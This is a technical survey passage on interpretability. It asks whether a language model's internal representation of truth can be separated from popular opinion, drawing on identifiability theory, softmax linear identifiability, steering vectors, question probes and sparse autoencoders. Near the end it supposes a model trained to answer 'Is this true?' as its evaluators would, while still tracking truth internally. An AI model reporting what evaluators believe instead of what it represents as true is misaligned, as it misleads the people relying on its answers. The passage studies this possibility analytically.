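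Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on pictures. Their theory does not predict this correlation, so they attribute it to the models' inductive bias. They suggest that the correlation has misled others into thinking that labels for a factor are enough to isolate it.

### Interventions

Interventions can separate factors that influence one another, as truth influences what people believe. An intervention changes how one factor arises without changing the mechanisms that produce the others. A perfect intervention also removes the influence of the factor's causes, as if someone chose at random which statements people believe.

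The most general guarantee comes from *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023). It allows any smooth, invertible mixing that stays the same in every data set. With two factors, it needs ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each factor, but we don't have to know which intervention targeted which factor. The intervention must change the factor's density everywhere, and the original and altered mechanisms must not be finely tuned to each other. With more factors, the theorem uses two different perfect interventions on each, and we must know which two data sets come from interventions on the same factor. Both results recover the factors up to order and an invertible function of each, along with the causal arrows between them. The paper also proves that no interventional data can remove the remaining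 ambiguity.

Recovering all the hidden factors generally requires an intervention on each one. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves that *d* − 1 single-factor interventions cannot recover all *d* factors under nonlinear mixing. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) shows that even when everything is linear, leaving one factor out makes some models indistinguishable. In that linear case, one intervention on each factor is enough.

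*Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and Shanmugam, 2024) shows that, with linear mixing, hidden factors can be recovered even when each intervention changes several unknown factors at once, provided the interventions are diverse enough. Recovery is full if the interventions are perfect, meaning that they cut a factor's dependence on its causes. Softer interventions, which alter that dependence without cutting it, recover each factor only up to its ancestors, so it may remain mixed with whatever causes it. A language model learned about the world largely from what people wrote, so popular opinion is plausibly among the causes of its beliefs, and softer interventions could fail to separate the two.

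### Restricted mixing

The oldest restriction is linear mixing, which independent component analysis can undo if at most one factor is Gaussian. Suppose *t* and *c* are each spread evenly over a range, with variance 1. If each statement is plotted by its two scores, the points fill a square, and a rotation visibly tilts that square. The average fourth power is 1.8 for each score, 2.4 for an equal blend of the two, and 3 for a Gaussian. Blending moves the scores towards a Gaussian, so one can recover the factors by looking for the directions that are least Gaussian.

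Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove that factors can be recovered from nonlinear mixing when it is polynomial. If the true mixing and the learned decoder are polynomials of the same degree, perfect reconstruction recovers the factors up to a linear mixing and a shift. They assume only that the factors vary in every dimension and that the polynomial's terms can be distinguished in the data, not that the factors are independent. For one factor *z* and degree 2, the decoder outputs combinations of the recovered factor *ẑ* and its square, and these must match combinations of *z* and *z*². If *ẑ* contained *z*², its square would contain *z*⁴, which the true mixing doesn't produce.

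This removes strange distortions but not a 45-degree rotation. It also needs at least one measurement for every possible term, unless most terms are absent. For 100 factors and degree 2, that is 5,151 measurements, already comparable to the number of entries in a large model's activation vector.

Ahuja and colleagues remove the remaining linear mixing by assuming that the range of each factor does not depend on the others, which is a weaker condition than independence. Truth and popularity may be correlated as long as every combination within their ranges can occur, including popular falsehoods and obscure truths. The possible combinations then fill a rectangle whose edges give the directions of the two factors. This identifies the factors up to order, shift and scale.

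Other restrictions limit how many factors affect each measurement, and this kind of sparsity motivates sparse autoencoders.

### Jumps in the density

In *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*, Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) keep the mixing general and use no side information, but they recover only which interval each factor falls in, such as "low", "middle" or "high".

Barin-Pacela and colleagues look for places where the factors' density jumps, because a smooth, invertible map cannot create or erase a jump. Knowing the density exactly would not be enough without jumps, since a smooth mixing can slide points along contours of equal density without changing the overall distribution. For example, rotating a Gaussian moves points around circles. The factors can be correlated, but each must have at least one jump, at a value that does not depend on the other factors. Together,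 the jumps must form a connected grid parallel to the axes. Any smooth map that straightens the warped grid in the data then recovers the correct cells, up to the order of the axes and the direction of each.

As a natural example, they mention that people and most objects stand or lie and seldom lean at 45 degrees, whatever the background. They also found a grid of sharp changes in NASA's exoplanet data, but their experiment covered only linear mixing.

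*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) introduces Cliff, a training criterion for nonlinear mixing. Finite data blur a jump in density into a steep slope, so Cliff rewards coordinates whose density changes sharply in a few places that stay the same as the other coordinates vary. Cliff outperformed the alternatives on all the paper's image benchmarks.

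### Which of these conditions could hold for truth

Some of these conditions are assumptions about the world, which may be false and may be impossible to check. Others restrict what a method can learn, and help only if those restrictions match the facts. Side information can also contain implicit labels. For example, a researcher who builds a data set by changing only the truth of statements has already used the knowledge that the method was supposed to supply.

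| Route | Where the information comes from | Counterpart for truth in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing, non-Gaussian factors | A restriction on the method, plus an assumption of independence | Partial: mixing may be nearly linear, but truth and popularity are correlated |
| Polynomial mixing, rectangular range | A restriction on the method, plus an assumption about possible combinations | Partial: popular falsehoods and obscure truths exist, but the edges may be hard to see |
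| Several settings or time order | An assumption, if the settings arise naturally; a disguised label, if someone chose them for their truthfulness | Plausible: subjects, periods and sources of text |
| Related pairs | Knowledge of what changed or stayed the same | Plausible, but not with contrast pairs alone |
| Interventions on single factors | Mostly a disguised label | Weak: nobody has a general way to change belief and nothing else |
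| Jumps in density | An assumption about every factor | Doubtful: confidence may jump, but other factors need jumps too |

Whether something counts as an assumption or a label depends on how someone obtained the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues allow either a time index or a class label as an auxiliary variable, and the mathematics is the same for both. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) notes that much of this literature relies on domain or class labels. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) acknowledges that anyone with interventions on every hidden factor already has partial knowledge of them all.

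Ahuja and colleagues prove that, with polynomial mixing, holding one factor constant is enough to recover it up to shift and scale. The recovered coordinate must stay constant in that data while everything else varies, so it cannot depend on any other factor. One way to hold a factor constant is to select examples that share its value. For truth, that means collecting thousands of true statements that vary in every other respect, which requires knowing that they are true.

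Anyone can build a contrast pair without knowing the answer to a question, by adding "Yes" and "No" to it. But changing "Yes" to "No" reverses both whether the completed statement is true and whether most people would agree with it. Both change even when most people are mistaken, though in opposite directions. No contrast pair changes only one of them, so the condition of Locatello and colleagues fails however many questions one asks. A method that assumes each pair changes only one factor could recover the wrong factors. The differences within pairs would form a cross, with one arm for questions that most people get right and the other for questions that they get wrong, and the method would return "true and popular" and "true but unpopular" as its two factors.

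A better pair might present the same claim about the luminiferous aether under two dates, 1870 and 2020. Educated opinion changed between those dates, but the truth of the claim did not. Building this pair requires knowing that the answer doesn't depend on the date, but not whether the aether exists. That is still knowledge about truth, though it is much easier to get than an answer and is available even for questions nobody can settle. The pair helps only if the model's activations represent the opinion of the period separately from the model's own belief.

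Natural settings are promising for a similar reason, since how much truth varies relative to popularity probably differs between physics, celebrity gossip and medical folklore. But the auxiliary-variable theorems also require the factors to be independent within each setting, and truth and popularity are still related within a single subject.

Intervening on a language model's belief alone is difficult. Training the model on documents that assert a new claim may change its belief, but it also changes the model's evidence about what people say. Training can also change how the network encodes these two factors, whereas the theorems require this mixing to stay fixed. Adding a vector to an activation leaves the network unchanged, but changing only belief this way requires already knowing its direction.

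The density route suits truth in one respect, because most users want only the coarse answer "true" or "false". The theorem applies to a continuous factor, such as the model's confidence, and would require the density of that confidence to jump sharply at the same value for every level of popularity. It would also require a jump in every other factor that shapes the activation, including tone and sentence length. The range of possible values must be connected, so the theorem would not apply if the model were never moderately confident and its statements fell into two separate groups.

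Even when a route recovers the factors, it does not identify which factor is which. In the two-collection example, the eigenvectors separate *t* from *c*, but we can tell which direction is *t* only if we know that the new collection varied more in truth.

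## What a language model's outputs determine about its internal representation

The recovery theorems so far use only data, sometimes with side information about where the data came from. With a trained language model, we can also get the probability it assigns to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens after any text, and we know the simple formula that computes these probabilities from its last activation. This formula leaves much less freedom than an arbitrary mixing function does. Under a mild condition, the last activations of two models with identical outputs can differ only by a linear transformation.

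### From probabilities back to activations

Let *x* be a text and *y* a possible next token. The network turns *x* into a last activation *f*(*x*), a vector of *M* numbers, and stores a vector *g*(*y*) of the same length for each token. The probability of *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y′*)),

where the sum runs over all tokens *y′*. This formula, called a softmax, covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Their proof takes only a few lines. For two tokens *y*₁ and *y*₀, the sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other, and taking logarithms gives

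log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) = *f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀)).

Now suppose a second model, with functions *f′* and *g′*, gives the same probabilities for every text. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so

*f*(*x*)·(*g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₀)) = *f′*(*x*)·(*g′*(*y*₁) − *g′*(*y*₀)).

Every pair of tokens gives another equation like this. Take *M* pairs, and make their difference vectors the columns of a matrix *L* for the first model and *L′* for the second. The equations become *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L′*ᵀ*f′*(*x*). If both matrices have inverses, then

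*f′*(*x*) = *A f*(*x*), with *A* = (*L′*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ.

The matrix *A* is the same for every text. The requirement that *L* and *L′* have inverses is called the diversity condition. It means that the differences between token vectors point in enough independent directions to span the space of activations, which takes at least *M* + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 entries per activation and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 769 required. A classifier with two outputs, "true" and "false", would determine only one direction.

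Anyone who knows the token vectors can compute the last activation, *f*(*x*), from the output probabilities by multiplying *M* of the log-ratios by (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹. The last activation therefore contains the same information as the next-token distribution, and a probe on it can find only beliefs that affect that distribution. Finding any other belief requires looking at earlier layers.

But the theorem does not cover earlier layers, which truth probes usually read. Several nonlinear steps separate these layers from the output and could undo a nonlinear distortion in them. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifying intermediate representations as still an open problem.

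Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear matching, the models' last-layer activations correlated with each other much more strongly than activations from three earlier layers did. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models do not have identical outputs.

### What an invertible matrix preserves

Suppose model A's last activation is (*t*, *h*), where *t* measures how true a statement is and *h* how widely people believe it, and model B's is (*t* + *h*, *h*). If model A's vector for each token is (*a*, *b*), let model B's be (*a*, *b* − *a*). Both models then compute *at* + *bh* for each token, so they give the same probabilities for every text.

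| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (*t*, *h*) | (*t* + *h*, *h*) |
| Probe that reads *t* | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe that reads *h* | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the two probes | 0 | −0.71 |
| Change in the activation when *t* rises by 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Change in the activation when *h* rises by 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Truth can be read with a linear probe in both models. For example, a true but unpopular statement with *t* = 1 and *h* = −1 has the activation (1, −1) in model A and (0, −1) in model B, and each model's truth probe gives 1. The truth and opinion probes are perpendicular in model A but point in partly opposite directions in model B. This angle is evidence about the coordinates a model happens to use, not about how its outputs depend on truth and opinion, so perpendicular probes don't show that a network keeps the two apart.

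A direction can measure truth perfectly and still change popularity when added to the activation, as with the coordinates *t* and *c* − *t* earlier. For example, adding model B's truth probe (1, −1) produces (*t* + *h* + 1, *h* − 1), which raises *t* by 2 and lowers *h* by 1.

Unsupervised methods that choose a direction by its variance can also return different concepts from two models that answer every question identically. If *t* and *h* are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, every direction in model A has the same variance, while the direction of greatest variance in model B reads 0.85*t* + 1.38*h*, which is mostly opinion.

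### Outputs that only nearly match

In practice, two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that even models with nearly equal outputs can have activations that are far from equivalent. They measure the gap between two models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference in log-probability over tokens, weighted by how likely each token is.

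The following example shows why this goes wrong. One model's activations form clusters around a circle, each near the vector of its correct token. A second model arranges the tokens in a different order and moves each cluster along with its token. Lengthening all the token vectors makes both models almost certain of the same correct token, so they differ only in the relative probabilities of the wrong tokens. The KL divergence gives that difference almost no weight, but the proof of linear identifiability depends on those relative probabilities. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two models' activations, after the best linear matching, never exceeded 0.001.

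Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in image classifiers that they trained twice with two-dimensional activations. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the average correlation after linear matching was only 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example doesn't show that models with nearly equal outputs can have different activations.

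A stricter distance between two models' outputs does guarantee similar activations when it is small enough. It measures how much the difference between the models' log-probabilities varies across texts and tokens, without discounting unlikely tokens. If this distance is ε, a measure of how far the activations are from a linear match is at most 2*M*ε, where M is the number of entries in an activation. With 4,096 entries, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar activations, so the activations of large models may match more closely than the bound guarantees.

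Someone who studies a single model can read all of its log-probabilities, however small, so this problem matters less to them than to anyone who assumes that a truth direction found in one model must exist in every model that predicts text equally well.

When the diversity condition fails, some parts of the activation have no effect on any token's probability, and two models with identical outputs can differ in those parts in any way, including nonlinearly. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that the parts that do affect the outputs are still related by an invertible linear map, even when the two models have activations of different lengths.

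Even the premise that training leads different models to the same distribution is an idealisation. A softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability, but many strings never occur, and Marconato and colleagues note that there may be no finite activation large enough to express the true distribution.

### Hidden concepts behind the text

Linear identifiability compares models with each other and does not mention hidden factors. Linking activations to concepts requires an assumption about how concepts produce text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts *c*, such as topic and sentiment, generates both the text so far and the next token, and that the text bears on the next token only through these concepts. A perfect predictor then satisfies

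*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c* | *x*),

with the sum running over all combinations of concepts. They set this equal to the softmax, take logarithms and obtain

*f*(*x*) ≈ *C* [log *p*(*c* | *x*)] + *b*,

where *C* is a matrix, *b* is a constant vector, and the brackets hold one log-probability for each combination of concepts. If the only concepts were truth and popularity, each with two values, there would be four entries, from "true and popular" to "false and unpopular".

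*Concept Component Analysis* derives a simpler list, with one entry for each value of each concept: log *p*(true | *x*), log *p*(false | *x*), log *p*(popular | *x*) and log *p*(unpopular | *x*). For 20 yes-or-no concepts, this shortens the list from about a million entries to 40. If the formula held, the activation would contain, in linear form, the model's log-probability that a statement is true.

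Both results rely on demanding assumptions, including the diversity condition and a model that has learned the true distribution of text. *Concept Component Analysis* also assumes that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about any concept, while Liu and colleagues assume this of the text and its next token together. This is plausible when the concept is the language of a paragraph, but much less so when it is the truth of a claim about an obscure fossil, and people most want a method without labels for claims of that kind.

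Both results also assume that the tokens used in the derivation carry nearly the same information about the concepts. Liu and colleagues find this intuitive, because one token usually reflects only a few concepts. But by Bayes' rule, the assumption implies that the concepts hardly affect the relative odds of those tokens. The derivation recovers the activation from those odds, so the assumption shrinks the signal along with the error.

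The concepts in the formula are causes of text, and facts usually influence text through what writers believe. Even if every assumption held, applying the formula to truth might therefore recover whether the writer believed the statement rather than whether it is true.

Liu and colleagues test a consequence of their theorem on 27 binary concepts in several families of language models. For each concept, they compute the difference between activations for words that differ only in that concept, and train a linear classifier on the same activations. As predicted, each difference aligns with its own classifier and hardly at all with the other 26. This is fairly weak support for the theorem, because each difference and its classifier come from the same labelled examples, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

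Neither formula gives the matrix *C*. *Concept Component Analysis* calls the unmixing "inherently ill-posed" and adds the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one text, much as a sparse autoencoder does.

### When networks keep concepts separate

Training alone might also separate the concepts. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out when this happens in classifiers that end in a softmax. They assume that *n* hidden factors determine the probability of each label through a separate softmax. Let *n′* be the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the labels, and *m* the number of entries in the activation. The table gives their results for a classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss.

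| Conditions | What the activation contains |
|---|---|
| *m* is at least *n′* | Linear mixtures of the factors, plus parts that do not affect the output |
| *m* is less than *n′* | In general, nonlinear distortions of the factors |
| *m*, *n* and *n′* are equal; factors and activations are never negative; the network keeps its activations small | One factor in each entry |
| *m* is at least *n′*; few factors are active at a time; the labels depend on the factors in a way that keeps sparse combinations distinct | Linear mixtures from which a sparse method can recover each factor |

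The third case shows how a preference for small activations can rule out a mixture. Suppose *t* and *h* are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, so they are never negative and the average of *t*² is 2. The mixture (*t* + *h*)/√2 has the same variance as *t*, but its average square is 3, so a network that keeps its activations small will not use it. The mixture (*t* − *h*)/√2 has an average square of only 1, but it is sometimes negative and the network's activations cannot be, which leaves only *t* and *h* as separate factors.

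This case does not apply directly to language models, because the activations that pass between layers can have negative entries. The linear result may not apply either, because with 50,000 tokens the output probabilities could depend on tens of thousands of independent combinations of factors, far more than the 768 entries in an activation of the smallest GPT-2. In a simulation with *n′* = 8, Zhou and Klindt found that nonlinear networks did better than linear ones when the activation had two, four or six entries, and that both were nearly perfect with eight or ten.

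Sparsity is the more promising approach for language models, but it only partly worked even in simulation. Unsupervised sparse recovery reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true factors when one factor was active at a time, and it did worse when more were active. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest open question in their account to be whether real data have a true set of sparse factors.

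### Vectors that have the same effect

If theory about concepts cannot name the truth direction, perhaps intervening can. A steering vector is a vector that someone adds to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour never singles out one such vector. For a small vector *v*, the change in the model's outputs is approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how fast each output changes with each entry of the activation. If some other vector *v*₀ has no effect, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

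*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*,

and *v* and *v* + *v*₀ change the outputs equally. Any multiple of *v*₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

The argument depends on such a *v*₀ existing. At the last layer, the diversity condition rules it out, because every change to the activation then changes some token's probability. At earlier layers, *J* varies from text to text, and *v*₀ would have to have no effect on the output for any of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to evidence that *J* has a low effective rank, which makes it likely that many vectors have little effect but doesn't show that any have none.

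A more serious problem is that the scores in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment probably don't measure steering. They built steering vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Adding a random perpendicular component to a steering vector barely changed how formal, polite or humorous the output scored. But random perpendicular vectors on their own also achieved between 95% and 102% of the steering vector's score. The scoring relied on word lists and stylistic features, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge ceiling effects. The mathematics gives a good reason not to treat a successful steering vector as the unique direction for its concept, but the experiment adds little further support.

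### Asking the model about truth

A more direct way to choose a direction is to ask the model whether a statement is true and look for the direction that predicts its reply. Marconato and colleagues study when this is possible. Let *s* be a statement and *q* a question that follows it, such as "Is this true?". The model represents the question linearly if there are a matrix *R* and a vector *r* such that, for every *s*,

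*f*(*s*, *q*) = *R f*(*s*) + *r*,

at least in the directions that separate the possible answers. It follows that

log *p*(Yes | *s*, *q*) − log *p*(No | *s*, *q*) = (*g*(Yes) − *g*(No))·(*R f*(*s*) + *r*) = θ·*f*(*s*) + *b*,

where θ = *R*ᵀ(*g*(Yes) − *g*(No)). A linear probe on the statement alone thus predicts how the model would answer if someone asked.

Their main theorem is that this property holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none of them, provided the property involves only the parts of the activation that affect the outputs. Under the diversity condition, the proof is short. If *f′* = *A f*, then *f′*(*s*, *q*) = *ARA*⁻¹*f′*(*s*) + *Ar*, so the second model also represents the question linearly, with the matrix *ARA*⁻¹ in place of *R*.

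Some kinds of linear structure lack this guarantee. Researchers often find that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Without the diversity condition, models with the same outputs are guaranteed to share such parallels only within the part of the space that affects the outputs. Plots of real models nonetheless show parallels in the full space, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that either the diversity condition holds or training favours more regular representations than the outputs require.

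The theorem does not establish whether real models have the property. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested for it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave each model a sentence with a question about it, such as whether it was true, and recorded the probabilities of the allowed answers. They then trained a linear probe to reproduce those probabilities from the activation for the sentence alone. The relation was largely linear for truthfulness and grammatical tense. It was weaker or depended on the model for the sentence's language and for whether the sentence was subjective. Rewording the question, for example by asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", had mixed effects.

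This method uses a prompt instead of truth labels, but it targets the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Llama-3.1 was poor at recognising subjective statements, yet Valer and colleagues could still approximately recover its wrong answers from the middle layers. A question about truth therefore leads to a truth direction only if the model answers it truthfully.

Suppose training has taught model A to answer "Is this true?" the way its evaluators would. Its answers then follow *h*, and the probe that predicts them is (0, 1), which reads the evaluators' opinion. The model may still use *t* elsewhere, for example to predict how an experiment in a story turns out. If it does, (1, 0) reads the truth as well as before. Every model with the same outputs contains both directions, in its own coordinates. The outputs can therefore determine the space in which a truth direction lies,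 but not which direction in that space is truth.

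## Features learned from activations alone

Asking a model "Is this true?" sets the target in advance. Researchers can instead learn a large set of features from the model's activations without a target, then search it for one that tracks truth or honesty. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns each activation into a written description. Training either one requires no truth labels, but someone still has to recognise truth or honesty in the results.

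### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each activation *x* has 768 entries. The SAE's dictionary holds 4,096 vectors, which researchers call atoms, and it rebuilds each activation from only 40 of them. The computation has four steps:

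1. An encoder gives every atom a score, *u* = *W*(*x* − *b*), where *W* is a learned matrix and *b* a learned vector.
2. The TopK rule keeps the *k* largest scores (here 40) and sets the rest to zero. The result is the code *z*.
3. A decoder adds up the chosen atoms in proportion to their scores, *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*, where the columns of *D* are the atoms.
4. Training adjusts *W*, *D* and *b* to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

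With four atoms and *k* = 2, scores of 0.1, 2.3, −0.4 and 1.2 become the code (0, 2.3, 0, 1.2). The reconstruction is 2.3 times the second atom plus 1.2 times the fourth, plus *b*. The error does not depend on whether any atom is meaningful to people. Researchers work that out afterwards by reading the texts on which an atom is most active.

### Why sparsity can rule out a blend

A model's outputs determine its last activations only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix, which can mix truth with popularity. Limiting an SAE to *k* active atoms per activation can remove this ambiguity. Suppose again that truth runs along (0.8, 0.6) and popularity along (−0.6, 0.8), and that each text engages only one of them, so the activations lie on two lines. With *k* = 1 and negative scores allowed, an SAE whose atoms are these two directions reconstructs every activation exactly. If both atoms are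 rotated by 45 degrees, each activation falls halfway between them, and using either atom alone leaves a squared error of 0.5 for an activation of length 1. With *k* = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly.

Truth and popularity probably don't behave this way, since almost every statement has some degree of both. Suppose both are always active and equally strong. Statements that are true and popular then have the activation (0.2, 1.4), true but unpopular ones have (1.4, −0.2), and the two kinds of false statement have the negatives of these. A dictionary with atoms along (0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, −0.2) can reconstruct each kind with one active atom, whereas a dictionary with separate atoms for truth and popularity needs two. The sparsest dictionary therefore mixes truth and popularity in each atom.

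Statisticians studied this problem as dictionary learning long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. If we already know the dictionary, a condition called the restricted isometry property, which Candès, Romberg and Tao used in 2005, guarantees that the codes are unique. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*z*‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code *z* and some δ below 1. Roughly, any small set of atoms must be close to perpendicular. To see why this helps, take two codes *z* and *z′* that each use *k* atoms and give the same reconstruction. Their difference uses at most 2*k* atoms, and *D*(*z* − *z′*) = 0. If the property holds for codes with 2*k* atoms, the left-hand inequality gives (1 − δ)‖*z* − *z′*‖² ≤ 0, so the two codes are identical. Nobody can check every combination in practice, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. An unknown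 dictionary also requires the atoms to occur in varied combinations, which the four kinds of statement above do not provide.

### When the dictionary is stable and the codes are not

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. They consider only this statistical identifiability and leave aside whether the atoms are the model's true concepts, because a real model has no known set of true concepts to compare them with.

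Their Theorem 3.2 shows that runs can produce the same dictionary but different codes. The proof places four atoms in one plane. For example, two of them could be truth, (1, 0), and popularity, (0, 1), and the other two could be blends, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). If a statement's activation is (1, 1), it equals truth plus popularity, but it also equals 0.75 times the sum of the two blends. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the activation exactly, so two runs with the same dictionary could differ on whether the truth atom is active. The dictionary in the proof is contrived, since all its atoms lie in a few dimensions, so the theorem shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

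Their positive result, Theorem 3.6, relaxes the isometry property so that it covers only combinations that occur. For two randomly chosen activations, the property must hold for every code that uses only atoms active in at least one of them. For every atom, there must also be pairs of activations that share that atom and no other, so no two atoms may always appear together. Finally, the scores within each combination must vary freely enough to fill out a region. If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, and the mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While verifying the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their original condition on scores was too weak and replaced it.

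For truth, the condition on shared atoms means that the model must sometimes represent whether something is true without representing whether people believe it, and vice versa. Ordinary text may contain such cases, but a data set of only plain factual statements could easily lack them.

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the standard SAE. They kept the *k* scores that are largest in absolute value, so that a single atom can cover both "true" and "false". They added a penalty pushing atoms that are likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. They also gave the encoder five steps to refine its code. The table compares pairs of runs that differ only in random seed. Overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

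| Version | Synthetic data: overlap | Synthetic data: similarity of atoms | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: similarity of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| Negative scores allowed | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| Penalty added | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share roughly 23 of the 40 active atoms, and 0.631 means about 31. On synthetic data, runs of the full method agree almost perfectly. On the language model, allowing negative scores helps most. Runs of the full method agree slightly less there than runs of the standard one, even though the full method reconstructs the activations best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is mostly that training does not reliably find the best solution.

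### Do the runs agree on the right features?

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings could learn substantially different dictionaries from different random seeds. If two runs produce incompatible lists of a model's concepts, at least one list is wrong or incomplete.

A run can also fail to recover the right features for reasons unrelated to seeds. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that activations are sums of sparse underlying features, and that there are more features than dimensions. Suppose that "true" and "sarcastic" point in exactly opposite directions, and that a sentence has 1.0 of the first and 0.8 of the second. They mostly cancel, leaving only the difference of 0.2 in the activation. In the solution that Cui and colleagues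 derive, the SAE assigns 0.2 to "true" and nothing to "sarcastic", although it reconstructs the activation perfectly. They prove that when features are so rare that almost no activation contains more than one, the best solution is unique and recovers every feature, provided that no two features point in partly the same direction. Truth fits both conditions poorly, since it applies to most statements and may well share part of its direction with popularity.

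Choi and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the encoder, which estimates the code in a single pass. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), finds each activation's code by solving a small optimisation problem, then updates the dictionary. It also penalises pairs of similar atoms that are active together. In 16 synthetic settings, ConSDL recovered the true atoms and scores almost perfectly. Standard TopK's atoms had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when it used about 3,000 atoms, but this fell to 0.18 with about 12,000.

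On activations from two language models and two vision models, ConSDL's atoms had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and their scores had a correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six other SAE methods, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best of them on each measure. All four models are small, with 768 entries per activation, and Choi and colleagues do not claim the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

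In the synthetic tests, methods whose runs agreed tended to recover the true features. The correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for scores. This is a good reason to prefer stable methods, but the synthetic activations were built as sums of a few atoms. If real activations do not have that form, or if truth and popularity nearly always occur together, every run could learn the same blend of features.

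More consistent dictionaries also tend to divide concepts more finely. Where an ordinary SAE has one atom for baseball, ConSDL has several, including atoms for team names, pitching and field positions. Truth might split in the same way, into separate atoms for correct geography and correct arithmetic, in which case no single atom would represent truth in general.

### Naming a feature is a form of supervision

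If an SAE has a truth atom, picking it out of 4,096 atoms takes 12 bits of information, since 2¹² = 4,096, and choosing its sign may take one more. With CCS, only the sign has to be chosen. The extra bits needed for the SAE have to come from examples or from descriptions of the atoms.

A person or a language model usually describes an atom by reading the texts on which the atom is most active and writing down what they have in common. A common test is whether the description predicts where the atom will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this test cannot distinguish a description of what the atom represents from a description of something correlated with it.

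This weakness matters a great deal for truth. If one atom tracks what the model believes and another tracks what most people believe, a labeller who reads sentences like "Cats are mammals" would call both "true statements". To tell the atoms apart, the labeller needs known popular errors, such as the luminiferous aether. That means labelling easy cases and hoping the chosen atom also works on hard ones. The SAE helps by narrowing the choice from every direction in the space to a few thousand candidates, but someone still has to tell truth from opinion.

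Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a "J-space", a small collection of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a particular word. An active pattern indicates that the model is representing that word internally, whether or not it goes on to write it. These word labels are not enough to identify the model's concept of truth either, since the pattern for "false" can be active while the model processes a claim that it represents as true.

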